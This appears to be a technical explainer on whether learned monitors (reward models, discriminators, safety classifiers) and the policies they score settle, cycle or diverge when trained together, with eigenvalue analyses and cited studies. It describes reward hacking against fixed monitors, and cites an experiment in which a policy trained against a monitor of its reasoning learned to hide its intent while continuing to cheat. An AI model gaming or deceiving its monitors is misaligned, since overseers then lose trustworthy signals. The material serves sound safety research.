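# Stability of monitors and policies that learn at different speeds

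## What happens when a monitor and a policy learn together

A *policy* is a model whose behaviour is shaped by training, such as a language model that writes replies or a program that plays a game. A *monitor* is any learned component that evaluates what the policy does. Examples include safety classifiers, which flag harmful text; reward models, which predict how much a person would like an output; and discriminators, which estimate whether an output came from the policy or from a set of reference examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an update makes high-reward outputs more likely. When the monitor supplies part of the reward, the policy learns to produce outputs that the monitor scores highly.

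The policy can also influence the monitor, because developers often update the monitor on the policy's recent outputs, so any change in the policy changes the monitor's training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of this loop, in which three processes ran at once. A policy played Atari games or moved simulated robots, people compared pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned to predict those comparisons and sent its latest parameters back to the policy's training. Whether such a loop settles, cycles or diverges depends partly on how fast each side learns.

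### Why anyone updates a monitor

A fixed monitor would be simpler and would avoid the feedback loop, but it allows *reward hacking*, where the policy raises the monitor's score without the behaviour the score was supposed to measure. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but true quality improves only for a while and then often declines.

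*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained as a counsellor. The reward model's score kept rising while the policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. A benchmark is also an imperfect measure, so *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true reward can be computed exactly. The policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, naming the factors that mattered. One monitor checked only whether the named factors were enough to determine the decision. The policy learned to add unnecessary factors, and in one late example it cited eight when only three determined the decision. The monitor's score reached 0.940 as the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

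Part of the cause is that training moves the policy away from the examples the monitor was trained on. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a frozen reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. By the halfway point, the reward model was scoring generated videos above real ones. It had not been trained on videos like these and, because it was frozen, never would be. The obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on current outputs, and Christiano and colleagues (2017) had already found a reason to do so. When they fitted a reward model only to early data, their Pong player learned to keep up endless volleys without scoring.

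Monitors also become outdated because the rules change. In the access-rule task, a monitor missing one important rule was wrong on 10.1% of the 124,416 possible cases, and a monitor missing a minor one was wrong on 2.3%. Arunkumar and colleagues class errors that mostly preserve the ranking of outputs as harmless, because the policy learns from which of its outputs score higher. Their evidence is a little uneven. Two runs with a monitor that combined related factors ended at 0.844 and 0.806, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for the runs with an exact monitor.

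### How one side comes to learn faster

The *speed ratio*, τ, is the monitor's learning rate divided by the policy's. A learning rate sets how far one update moves a model's settings, so the monitor learns faster when τ is above 1. The ratio can greatly affect performance. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated robot whose policy trained against an adapting model of its environment (an adversary, not a monitor). The robot's score collapsed to about 3.3 when both learning rates were 0.01, but performance was high when the policy's rate was 0.0001, a ratio of 100.

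How fast each side learns depends on how many steps it takes as well as on its learning rate. In Su and colleagues' co-evolving method, the reward model takes ten steps for each generator step. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026) accounts for both factors with a cumulative update scale of M × η, where M is the number of steps a side takes per period and η is its learning rate. If the learning rates are equal and the monitor takes ten steps for each policy step, the effective ratio of monitor speed to policy speed is roughly 10.

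The learning rates in a configuration file are not enough to tell how fast the monitor learns relative to the policy, because the number of steps each takes also matters. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) examines three code libraries for safe reinforcement learning in which a penalty serves as the monitor. In all three, the penalty takes one step per batch of experience while the policy takes many. If the penalty's learning rate is five times the policy's but the policy takes forty steps for each penalty step, the penalty learns at an eighth of the policy's speed.

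How often the monitor changes, and how late, also matters. In Baldo and colleagues' method, a second language model reads 32 recent outputs every five policy steps and writes at most one new penalty. It runs in the background, and any new penalty takes effect in the first batch after it finishes. Exploits can grow in the meantime. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With the method running, the share rose in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered the habit. A large learning rate cannot make up for this delay, since the monitor has nothing to apply it to.

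The faster side needs its speed to keep up with a target that moves as the other side learns. One side's *best response* is the setting that would be optimal for it if the other side held still. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the monitor's best response to a policy θ as φ\*(θ), and treat a monitor trained nearly to convergence between policy updates as a follower that responds to the policy. The *tracking error* is the distance between the monitor's current setting φ and φ\*(θ). *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a different two-speed algorithm, the fast side's tracking error enters the slow side's updates as a disturbance.

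A rough size for the error follows from two assumptions. Suppose that a policy step of length s moves the best response by at most Ks, a bound of the kind that *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives for its own two-speed method. Suppose also that the monitor closes a fraction c of the remaining gap each round. Then

$$e_{t+1} \le (1-c)\,e_t + Ks,$$

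and the error e eventually falls to about Ks/c or less. Halving the policy's step halves that bound, and so does doubling the fraction that the monitor closes. But K may be large. If a small change in the policy calls for a very different monitor, a comfortable-looking speed ratio can still leave the monitor far behind.

### Settling, cycling and running away

We can show the three outcomes with two numbers. A *fixed point* is a pair of settings, one for the policy and one for the monitor, at which neither side's update changes anything. Let x be the policy's use of some exploit minus its use at the fixed point, and let y be the monitor's penalty on that exploit minus the penalty at the fixed point. Suppose a disturbance moves the pair to x = 1 and y = 0.

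| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling: exploit x | 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Settling: penalty y | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Cycling: exploit x | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cycling: penalty y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running away: exploit x | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
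| Running away: penalty y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

In the settling case, the monitor's best response is a penalty equal to x. Each round, the monitor moves the penalty halfway to x, and the policy then lowers x by a quarter of the new penalty, so τ = 2. The monitor lags behind the policy: in round 5, the exploit x is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.49, a tracking error of 0.24. But the lag does little harm, and both x and the penalty approach zero.

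In the cycling case, the monitor adds x to its penalty each round, the policy subtracts the new penalty from x, and nothing pulls the penalty back as the exploit disappears. The penalty overshoots, the policy overcorrects, and after six rounds the pair is back where it started. Changing the speeds does not help. With rates of 2 and ½ instead of 1 and 1, which makes τ = 4, x takes exactly the same values. The pair lacks *damping*, meaning whatever makes oscillations around a fixed point shrink. If the monitor regains its pull towards the best response and both rates stay at 1, the pair reaches the fixed point in two rounds.

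The runaway case differs from the cycle in one respect only. The policy responds to the previous round's penalty instead of the new one. That single round of delay makes the swings grow sixteenfold in eight rounds. (An eigenvalue test can tell the three cases apart without running the loop.)

Real training runs show versions of all three. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model together with a discriminator. Cheating on a coding task rose around step 30, then fell back to near zero. In another task, when the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely.

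Instability usually looks more like a slide in one direction than like growing swings, because a policy can't use an exploit in more than 100% of its outputs. The slide is easiest to see when the monitor has no source of information independent of the policy. *Co-RL* (2026) examines a method in which a language model treats the majority among its own answers as correct. Wrong majorities reinforced themselves, and performance collapsed late in training. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), the same trainable weights, 0.96% of the model's parameters, learned both to write programs and to judge them. The pass rate in training rose while the score on a separate programming test fell.

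Training can collapse even when a separate monitor learns continually. Su and colleagues tried an online reward model without the terms that tie the generator's target to matched real videos. They tested two generator learning rates, and the lower one delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The motion score dropped from 84 at step 350 to 17 at step 450 at the higher rate, and from 90 at step 300 to 19 at step 750 at the lower rate.

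### Stable does not mean safe

A fixed point is *stable* if the pair returns to it after a small disturbance. That is a claim about motion. Whether the policy behaves acceptably once it gets there is a separate matter, and Gauthier and colleagues prove that the two can come apart. They consider a reward model so simple that it can only hold that more of something is better. Each round the policy picks its best output against that reward model, less a cost for large outputs, and the reward model then takes one step to correct its error on the output. Everything happens along a line, with the policy at position r. Leaving out an optional shrinkage term, the rule is

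$$r_{t+1} = r_t\left(1 + \frac{\eta}{\beta}\,U(r_t) - \eta\, r_t^2\right),$$

where η is the reward model's learning rate, β the weight on the size cost and U the true value of the output.

Suppose U(r) = 4·exp(−(r − 1)²), so that the best output is at r = 1 and is worth 4. The policy starts at r = 0.5, with η = 0.05 and β = 1. It reaches 1.02 after five rounds, but then passes 1.44 in round 8 and settles at about 1.63, where the output is worth 2.67, less than the 3.12 it was worth at the start. This fixed point is stable, since each round shrinks a small disturbance by more than half.

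Worse, the reward model's score at that point is also 2.67. The model is exactly right about the policy's current outputs, so an accuracy check on fresh outputs would show no error. Its predictions are wrong for outputs the policy doesn't produce, and retraining on the policy's own outputs will not reveal this.

This is an idealised case, and a monitor that could represent a peak would have a better chance. In small neural-network experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found such failures particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true value, and more capacity could help substantially. But a capable monitor can also settle into a bad state. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitors and policies often converge on shared blind spots. It cites an experiment where training against a monitor of the policy's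 written reasoning taught the policy to hide its intent there while it went on cheating, which can look like success on a dashboard.

Instability, conversely, can be tolerable. The cycle in the table swings as widely as the disturbance that began it, so a disturbance of 0.01 gives swings of 0.01 forever. If an exploit's share of outputs varies by a tenth of a percentage point around a level the developers accept, they may have no reason to care. They should still look at the worst point of the cycle and at the point where training stops, because they will release the policy from that point.

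### Three situations in which monitors change

Sometimes the monitor and the policy both update during one training run, as with the discriminator of Damani and colleagues. There are now enough experiments of this kind with language models to compare. In other cases, developers train the policy against a frozen reward model, collect new outputs and labels, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wang and colleagues report that this retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each round.

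Sometimes the monitor also changes after release, while people are using the model it monitors. The policy may then be frozen, and its users or attackers may adapt instead, or the next version of the model may, if developers train it on what the monitor flagged. Gauthier and colleagues connect their retraining loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are later judged on, but their experiments cover only training.

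Most of the evidence on learning speeds concerns discriminators and reward models, whose scores enter the policy's reward directly at every update. A safety classifier that blocks outputs after release influences the policy only if someone uses its results in training, which usually happens late and in batches. The mathematics of delay and damping should still apply, but the speed ratios that worked for a video generator or a story writer may well not, and few experiments have tested them on deployed classifiers.

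## Testing whether the pair settles or cycles

The settling, cycling and runaway pairs have very similar update rules, and it took eight rounds of arithmetic to tell them apart. A short calculation on the rules distinguishes them without running the loop. It treats the policy and the monitor as one system, makes a linear approximation near a fixed point, and works out whether a small disturbance shrinks, circles or grows.

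### From update rules to eigenvalues

Let θ be the policy's setting and ψ the monitor's. If training steps are very small, training looks like continuous motion, with one equation for the policy's rate of change, θ̇, and one for the monitor's, ψ̇. Both rates are zero at a fixed point. Close to it, they are roughly proportional to the displacements of θ and ψ, and the *Jacobian* J collects the constants of proportionality:

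$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\partial\dot\theta/\partial\theta & \partial\dot\theta/\partial\psi\\ \partial\dot\psi/\partial\theta & \partial\dot\psi/\partial\psi\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries show how each side reacts to its own displacement from the fixed point. A negative diagonal entry means damping, since that side moves back towards the fixed point by itself. The off-diagonal entries show how each side reacts to the other's displacement. In an adversarial pair they have opposite signs, because more exploitation raises the penalty and a higher penalty reduces exploitation.

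Each *eigenvalue* λ of J describes one pattern in the resulting motion, a displacement whose size changes over time as e^{λt}. An eigenvalue can be a complex number, a + ib. The pattern shrinks at rate |a| if the real part a is negative and grows at that rate if a is positive. If the imaginary part b is nonzero, the pair circles the fixed point once every 2π/|b| units of time. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and unstable if any has a positive one. If the largest real part is zero, the linear approximation cannot determine whether the fixed point is stable.

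Real training moves in steps, so the test for it uses the rule that turns one round's settings into the next round's, instead of rates. Disturbances shrink if every eigenvalue of this rule's Jacobian has absolute value below 1, and grow if any has absolute value above 1. When the monitor and policy update simultaneously with step size h, each eigenvalue λ of the continuous system becomes 1 + hλ.

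Of the three pairs in the earlier table, the settling pair has eigenvalues of about 0.69 ± 0.17i, with absolute value 0.71, so its swings shrink by roughly 29% a round. The cycling pair has 0.5 ± 0.87i, with absolute value exactly 1 and a rotation of 60 degrees a round, so it returned to its start after six rounds. The runaway pair has 1 ± i, with absolute value √2, so its swings grew sixteenfold in eight rounds.

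Stepwise eigenvalues can also be negative, in which case the system overshoots on every step. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the eigenvalue to classify how a moving average of a language model's past weights lags behind the model during training. The lag decays steadily if the eigenvalue is between 0 and 1, flips sign each step while shrinking if it is between −1 and 0, and diverges if it is below −1.

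### The simplest pair that cycles

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator (the policy) to produce outputs that a discriminator (the monitor) cannot tell from real data. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces this to a model with one parameter on each side, called the Dirac-GAN. Every real data point is 0. The policy always outputs the number θ, and the monitor gives any output x the suspicion score ψx. Training moves ψ to raise the score of the policy's output and moves θ to lower that score.

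Near the fixed point at θ = ψ = 0, the choice of loss function matters only through one number, c, which measures how strongly the two sides react to each other. It is 0.5 for the usual logistic loss. With a speed ratio τ and a damping term γ on the monitor, the equations are

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-c\,\psi,\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=\tau\,(c\,\theta-\gamma\,\psi),$$

so that

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-c\\ \tau c&-\tau\gamma\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=\frac{-\tau\gamma\pm\sqrt{\tau^2\gamma^2-4\tau c^2}}{2}.$$

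Without damping (γ = 0), the eigenvalues are ±ic√τ. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) points out that the real part is zero for every τ. A faster monitor changes only the imaginary part. With c = 0.5, one cycle takes 12.6 units of time at τ = 1 and 6.3 at τ = 4. The linear equations also keep τθ² + ψ² constant, so if θ swings between −1 and 1, the monitor's ψ swings over the same range at τ = 1 but between −2 and 2 at τ = 4.

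The cause is the same overshoot as in the earlier cycling pair. Because ψ rises as long as θ is positive, it peaks just as θ reaches 0 and pushes θ below 0.

Even a fast monitor can't prevent this by staying close to its best response, because the undamped monitor has no best response. Mescheder and colleagues note that whenever θ is not exactly 0, no ψ is optimal, because a steeper slope always scores better. The tracking error is therefore infinite at any speed, and the bound on it from the previous section doesn't apply. In their simulations, giving the two sides different learning rates did not help the pair converge.

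Eigenvalues with zero real part do not, in general, determine whether the pair settles or cycles. Mescheder and colleagues also studied a common variant of the GAN loss that has exactly the same eigenvalues. In that variant, the terms that the linear approximation drops pull the continuous system inwards, but very slowly. The distance from equilibrium falls as one over the square root of time, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as long.

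### Simultaneous and alternating steps

In continuous time, the undamped pair circles forever. With real steps it can do worse. Suppose both sides update simultaneously, each reacting to the other's previous setting. At τ = 1 the pair should follow a circle, but each update moves it in a straight line along the tangent, which ends slightly outside the circle. By Pythagoras, the distance from the fixed point grows by a factor of √(1 + h²c²) per step. For general τ the factor is

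$$\sqrt{1+h^2c^2\tau},$$

if distance is measured so that the continuous orbit counts as a circle. With h = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the distance grows about 3.5-fold in 1,000 steps at τ = 1 and about 145-fold at τ = 4. Here a faster monitor does real harm.

Smaller steps only slow the growth. Halving h to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 2,000, which covers the same stretch of training, still gives 1.9-fold growth at τ = 1. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls the gap between the steps and the continuous motion "discretisation drift" and derives corrected continuous equations that include it. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) applies the correction to the Dirac-GAN. The sum of the two eigenvalues changes from zero to positive for any learning rates, so the corrected system spirals outwards.

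Alternating updates, in which one side moves and the other then reacts to the new setting, behave differently. For the undamped Dirac-GAN, the two stepwise eigenvalues multiply to exactly 1, and both have absolute value 1 as long as hc√τ is below 2, so the pair stays in a bounded cycle. At h = 0.1 and c = 0.5, this holds for any τ below 1,600. Mescheder and colleagues derived the same limit for several updates per turn, with √(n_g n_d) in place of √τ, where n_g and n_d are the numbers of policy and monitor updates. Extra monitor steps thus act much like a higher learning rate, and neither stops the cycle.

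Simultaneous and alternating updates also behave differently when each side has more than one parameter. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) covers bilinear games, in which each side's loss is linear in its own settings. In these games, simultaneous updates diverge at every step size, while alternating updates stay bounded if the step size is within a limit set by the strongest interaction between the sides. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that alternating updates approximately preserve the distance to equilibrium, so they don't approach it.

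In the one-parameter game analysed in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the average of all settings produced by alternating updates approaches the fixed point at a rate of one over the number of steps, even though the current settings keep cycling and never approach it. An averaged policy may therefore be acceptable to release when the latest checkpoint is not.

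Whether a pipeline's updates alternate depends on which versions of the monitor and policy produced the training data, so the order of lines in the code can mislead. If the policy trains on scores from the old monitor, and the monitor trains on outputs from the old policy, the updates are simultaneous even when one runs after the other. To make them alternate, a developer has to rescore the policy's batch with the new monitor or train the monitor on outputs from the new policy.

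### What damping adds

In the next case, γ = 0.5 and c is still 0.5. The decay rate is how far the largest real part of any eigenvalue lies below zero, because the pattern that decays most slowly determines how long the pair takes to settle.

| Speed ratio τ | Eigenvalues | Decay rate | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 ± 0.43i | 0.25 | Inward spiral |
| 4 | −1 and −1 | 1.00 | Direct approach |
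| 16 | −0.54 and −7.46 | 0.54 | Direct approach, slower |
| 64 | −0.51 and −31.5 | 0.51 | Direct approach, slower still |

The pair settles in continuous time at every ratio in the table, and in fact at any τ above zero. But speeding up the monitor helps only up to a point. While the expression under the square root is negative, both eigenvalues have real part −τγ/2, so the decay rate rises in proportion to τ. Once that expression turns positive, the eigenvalues split. One becomes more and more negative, and the other moves back towards zero. The best ratio lies where the square root vanishes:

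$$\tau^2\gamma^2=4\tau c^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau_{\text{best}}=\frac{4c^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

The rates level off because a damped monitor has a best response, ψ = cθ/γ. A very fast monitor stays very close to it, and the policy then follows dθ/dt = −(c²/γ)θ. Its decay rate is c²/γ, or 0.5 here, and extra monitor speed cannot raise it. At the best ratio the rate is 2c²/γ, twice as high. So in continuous time, a monitor that is too fast lowers the decay rate by at most half, while one that is too slow lowers it further the slower it gets.

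Simulations in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* fit the formula. With γ = 0.3, for which the best ratio is about 11, the pair converged faster at τ = 8 than at τ = 16, although it still circled a little at 8 and not at 16. With γ = 1, the best ratio is 1, and every higher ratio tried slowed convergence.

Speed and damping therefore do different jobs. With no damping, no speed ratio makes this pair settle. With some damping, speed becomes useful, and a lightly damped pair can even settle faster than a heavily damped one if its monitor is quick enough: the best achievable rate is 1.67 at γ = 0.3 but only 0.5 at γ = 1. (In some other games a fixed point becomes stable only above a minimum speed ratio, so the advice to choose any τ above zero is particular to this one.)

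Step size adds two limits that the table doesn't show. One is that a very fast monitor can overshoot its own best response. At τ = 64 and h = 0.1, simultaneous updates multiply one pattern by 1 − 3.15 = −2.15 on every step, so the pair diverges. With the other values unchanged, divergence starts at a ratio of about 41.

Damping can also be too weak for the step size. For an eigenvalue −a ± ib, Mescheder and colleagues show that simultaneous updates converge only if h is below 2a/(a² + b²), which is small when rotation is strong and damping is weak. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) had earlier attributed much of the poor convergence of GAN training to these conditions. For the Dirac-GAN, the bound on h is equivalent to γ > hc², so γ must exceed 0.025 when h = 0.1 and c = 0.5. If γ is 0.01, the continuous test predicts that the pair settles. Over 1,000 steps at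 τ = 1, however, its swings roughly double under simultaneous updates, while under alternating updates they shrink to about 61% of their original size.

Rosca and colleagues report a similar case. The continuous equations predict convergence, but with a step of 0.2, simultaneous updates diverge and alternating updates converge. They also find that the penalties needed to guarantee convergence grow in proportion to the learning rates, so a developer who raises the learning rates of a stable pair may have to raise the damping too.

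### Where the damping comes from

In the Dirac-GAN, γ comes from adding (γ/2)ψ² to the monitor's loss. This term penalizes both the weight and the gradient, because ψ is the monitor's only weight and also the slope of its score. In a neural network, weight decay shrinks all the weights, whereas a gradient penalty limits how sharply the score changes when the input changes slightly, and allows large weights where they don't make the score steeper.

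Mescheder and colleagues proposed two gradient penalties. R₁ penalises the squared gradient of the monitor's score at real examples, and R₂ does so at the policy's outputs. Both push the monitor towards a flat score, which gives the policy no gradient to follow once it matches the real data. To damp the pair, a penalty has to pull the monitor towards its setting at the fixed point, which here is a flat score. WGAN-GP, a popular alternative, pushes the size of the gradient towards a fixed number above zero, and Mescheder and colleagues prove that training the Dirac-GAN with it does not converge.

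Variety in the monitor's training data can also provide damping. The Dirac-GAN lacks damping partly because its real data sit at a single point, where the slope of the score has no effect on how well the monitor does. If random noise of standard deviation σ is added to both real and generated examples, an unnecessary slope increases the monitor's loss. For the logistic loss, this noise acts like γ = σ²/2. By extension, a safety classifier trained on varied labelled examples around the behaviour in question probably has some damping already, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

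Damping a safety monitor has a cost that the Dirac-GAN hides. A discriminator's ideal final state is indifference, so pulling ψ towards zero does no harm. A safety monitor usually has to keep up some pressure, because the exploit remains profitable. Suppose the policy gains from the exploit at a constant rate b, so that dθ/dt = b − cψ. The fixed point moves to ψ = b/c and θ = γb/c². With b = 0.1 and both c and γ at 0.5, the exploit settles at 0.2 instead of 0. The pair is stable, but some exploitation is permanent, and it grows with γ. This favours light damping with a faster monitor over heavy damping. (Engineers know the same residual error from proportional control.)

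The damping can also act on the policy. Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, keep a moving average of the generator's weights and penalise the generator when its outputs differ from those of the averaged version. In the Dirac-GAN, the average becomes a third variable, so the Jacobian is 3 × 3. They prove that all three eigenvalues have negative real parts for any positive learning rates and penalty weight. Without the penalty, the average circled in a tighter orbit than the generator, but neither converged.

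This kind of penalty vanishes when the policy stops moving, because the policy then equals its average. Adding the constant gain b to Nowinowski and Krawiec's equations leaves the fixed point at θ = 0, so the pair settles with no exploitation left. Damping the policy is therefore attractive for safety monitors in principle, although their proof and experiments concern image generators.

### Monitors and policies with many parameters

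With more parameters, each entry of the Jacobian becomes a block:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-B^{\mathsf T}\\ \tau B&-\tau Q\end{pmatrix}.$$

B describes how the monitor reacts to each change in the policy, and replaces c. Q contains the monitor's damping, and replaces γ. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with R₁ or R₂, GAN training converges from any start close enough to the fixed point if the learning rates are small enough. Their proof mainly requires that the policy can reproduce the real data exactly, that the loss has a suitable shape, and that the monitor can detect any change that moves the policy's outputs away from the real data.

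The detection condition matters most for safety. If the monitor does not react to some change in the policy, the corresponding column of B is zero (for a suitable choice of coordinates), and J has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Nothing then pulls the policy back along that direction, so it can drift towards an exploit that the monitor cannot represent. A higher learning rate or a stronger penalty on the monitor cannot help, because both act only through B.

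*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* uses the same block structure to show that the fixed point can be stable only if the discriminator has at least half as many parameters as the generator. Taken literally, this would rule out most safety classifiers, which are far smaller than the language models they check. But many settings of a large network produce the same behaviour, and drifting among them is harmless. Mescheder and colleagues allow for this by proving convergence to a set of equivalent settings. It is more useful for a developer to know how many distinct kinds of bad behaviour the monitor can detect, which is hard to infer from its parameter count.

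Weak detection is also a problem. Suppose a monitor with γ = 0.5 and τ = 4 reacts to one exploit with strength c = 0.5 and to another with c = 0.1. The first decays at a rate of 1 and the second at about 0.02, so the subtler exploit takes about 50 times as long to disappear. The best speed ratio is 4 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so no single ratio suits both.

Very strong signals can also cause instability. *Effective Covariance Dynamics in Solvable High-Dimensional GANs* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) analyses a simplified, very high-dimensional GAN whose training can be described exactly. The generator fully recovers the structure of the data only if every feature's strength lies within an interval set by the two learning rates and the noise level. Features below the interval are too weak to learn, and a feature above it destabilises the recovered solution. Correlations between features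 can push their combined strength over the upper limit.

The convergence result also holds for a newer loss. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built a modern baseline GAN whose discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one. In the one-parameter case a real example always scores 0, so the equations are the same as the Dirac-GAN's and the undamped pair cycles. Huang and colleagues prove that either R₁ or R₂ makes the full version converge when training starts near the fixed point, under assumptions close to those of Mescheder and colleagues. The main change to those assumptions is that the ideal discriminator may give real data any constant score instead of zero, since the loss depends only on differences between scores.

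### When the test misleads

The eigenvalue test is local, meaning it describes only what happens after a small disturbance from a fixed point, and training usually starts far from one. Huang and colleagues encountered this limit when training on a test set of stacked handwritten digits. R₁ alone satisfies their theorem, but training with it diverged early, and varying the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images, which R₁ does not cover. Adding R₂ made training stable. For a safety monitor, the analogous precaution would be to apply the penalty to the policy's current outputs as well as to the reference examples.

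The test also requires smooth updates that depend only on the current settings. Monitors for language models often don't meet this requirement. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a discriminator that takes several steps per policy update, trains on stored outputs from earlier iterations and has its rewards clipped to a fixed range. Once a reward reaches the edge of that range, further changes in the monitor don't affect it, so the interaction c drops to zero there.

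Adding a *replay buffer* of stored outputs to the test as a third variable shows that it can destabilise a pair that would otherwise settle. With c = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the continuous pair settles. Suppose the monitor instead reacts only to a running average of past policies, which closes a tenth of its gap to the current policy per unit of time. The largest real part of the eigenvalues is then about +0.08, and the pair diverges because the monitor is penalising behaviour the policy no longer produces. If half of the monitor's data comes from the current policy, the pair barely settles. The model leaves out the main benefit of a buffer, which is to keep the monitor from forgetting old exploits, so the result is a reason to mix in fresh outputs rather than to avoid buffers.

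There is still little evidence from language models. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model against a language model that generates reasoning steps. It proves convergence for a regularised version with a modified update rule, but leaves open whether large-scale training is stable. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) applies the linear test to a common reinforcement learning method on grade-school mathematics problems. Training looked stable for all three models tested, because the training curves stayed bounded and fluctuated only weakly, as they would with stable eigenvalues. The analysis covers only the policy's own dynamics and does not include a learning monitor.

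Finally, the test needs a fixed point, and in a large training run nobody knows where it is or can write down the full Jacobian, but the eigenvalues can be estimated from the run itself. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) compresses the recorded training states of a GAN into a few dimensions, fits a linear rule to them and checks whether the largest absolute eigenvalue is below 1. A cruder estimate needs only a plot of the swings. Suppose an exploit's share of outputs peaks at 8 percentage points above its usual level, and the next peak, 60 steps later, is 4 points above. The swings have halved, so the absolute value of the dominant eigenvalue is about 0.5^(1/60), or 0.989 per step. If successive peaks are equally high, the pair has no effective damping or something keeps disturbing it. If the peaks rise, the pair is unstable at the current learning rates.

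## Choosing which side learns faster, and by how much

When the swings in a training run keep growing, the speed ratio is one of the easiest settings to change. The ratio affects the eigenvalues and also determines which side adapts to which, so the same monitor and policy can reach different outcomes depending on which one learns faster.

### The slower side leads

Suppose an email provider replaces its spam filter every few months, while spammers revise their messages every week. That gives the spammers plenty of time to find messages that get past each filter before the provider replaces it. The provider therefore needs a filter that still works after the spammers have adapted to it, not just one that catches last month's spam. Now suppose the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours. Most messages designed to beat the current filter will meet a newer one, so a sensible spammer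 looks for messages that still get through after the filter has adapted to them.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, use this example to argue that update frequency determines the order of play. The faster side has time to reach its best response between two moves of the slower side, so the slower side is the *leader*. It commits to a setting, and its results depend on how the faster side, the *follower*, responds. The policy leads when the speed ratio is high, and the monitor leads when the ratio is well below 1.

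People have already learned to lead fast algorithms. Zrnic and colleagues cite field research on ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to make the platform's pricing algorithm detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on. The drivers could rely on the algorithm's response because it came quickly.

Two kinds of equilibrium correspond to the two ways of playing. Let x be the leader's setting and f(x, y) its cost, and let y be the follower's setting and g(x, y) its cost. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither side can lower its cost by changing alone:

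$$f(x^*,y^*)\le f(x,y^*)\ \text{ for all } x,\qquad g(x^*,y^*)\le g(x^*,y)\ \text{ for all } y.$$

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader's choice is the best one given that the follower will respond to it. If the follower has a single best response r(x) to each x, the condition is

$$f(x^*,r(x^*))\le f(x,r(x))\ \text{ for all } x,\qquad y^*=r(x^*).$$

When several responses are equally good for the follower, the definition in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) uses the one that is worst for the leader. Either kind of equilibrium is *local* if the inequalities hold only for nearby settings, which is usually the most anyone can establish for neural networks.

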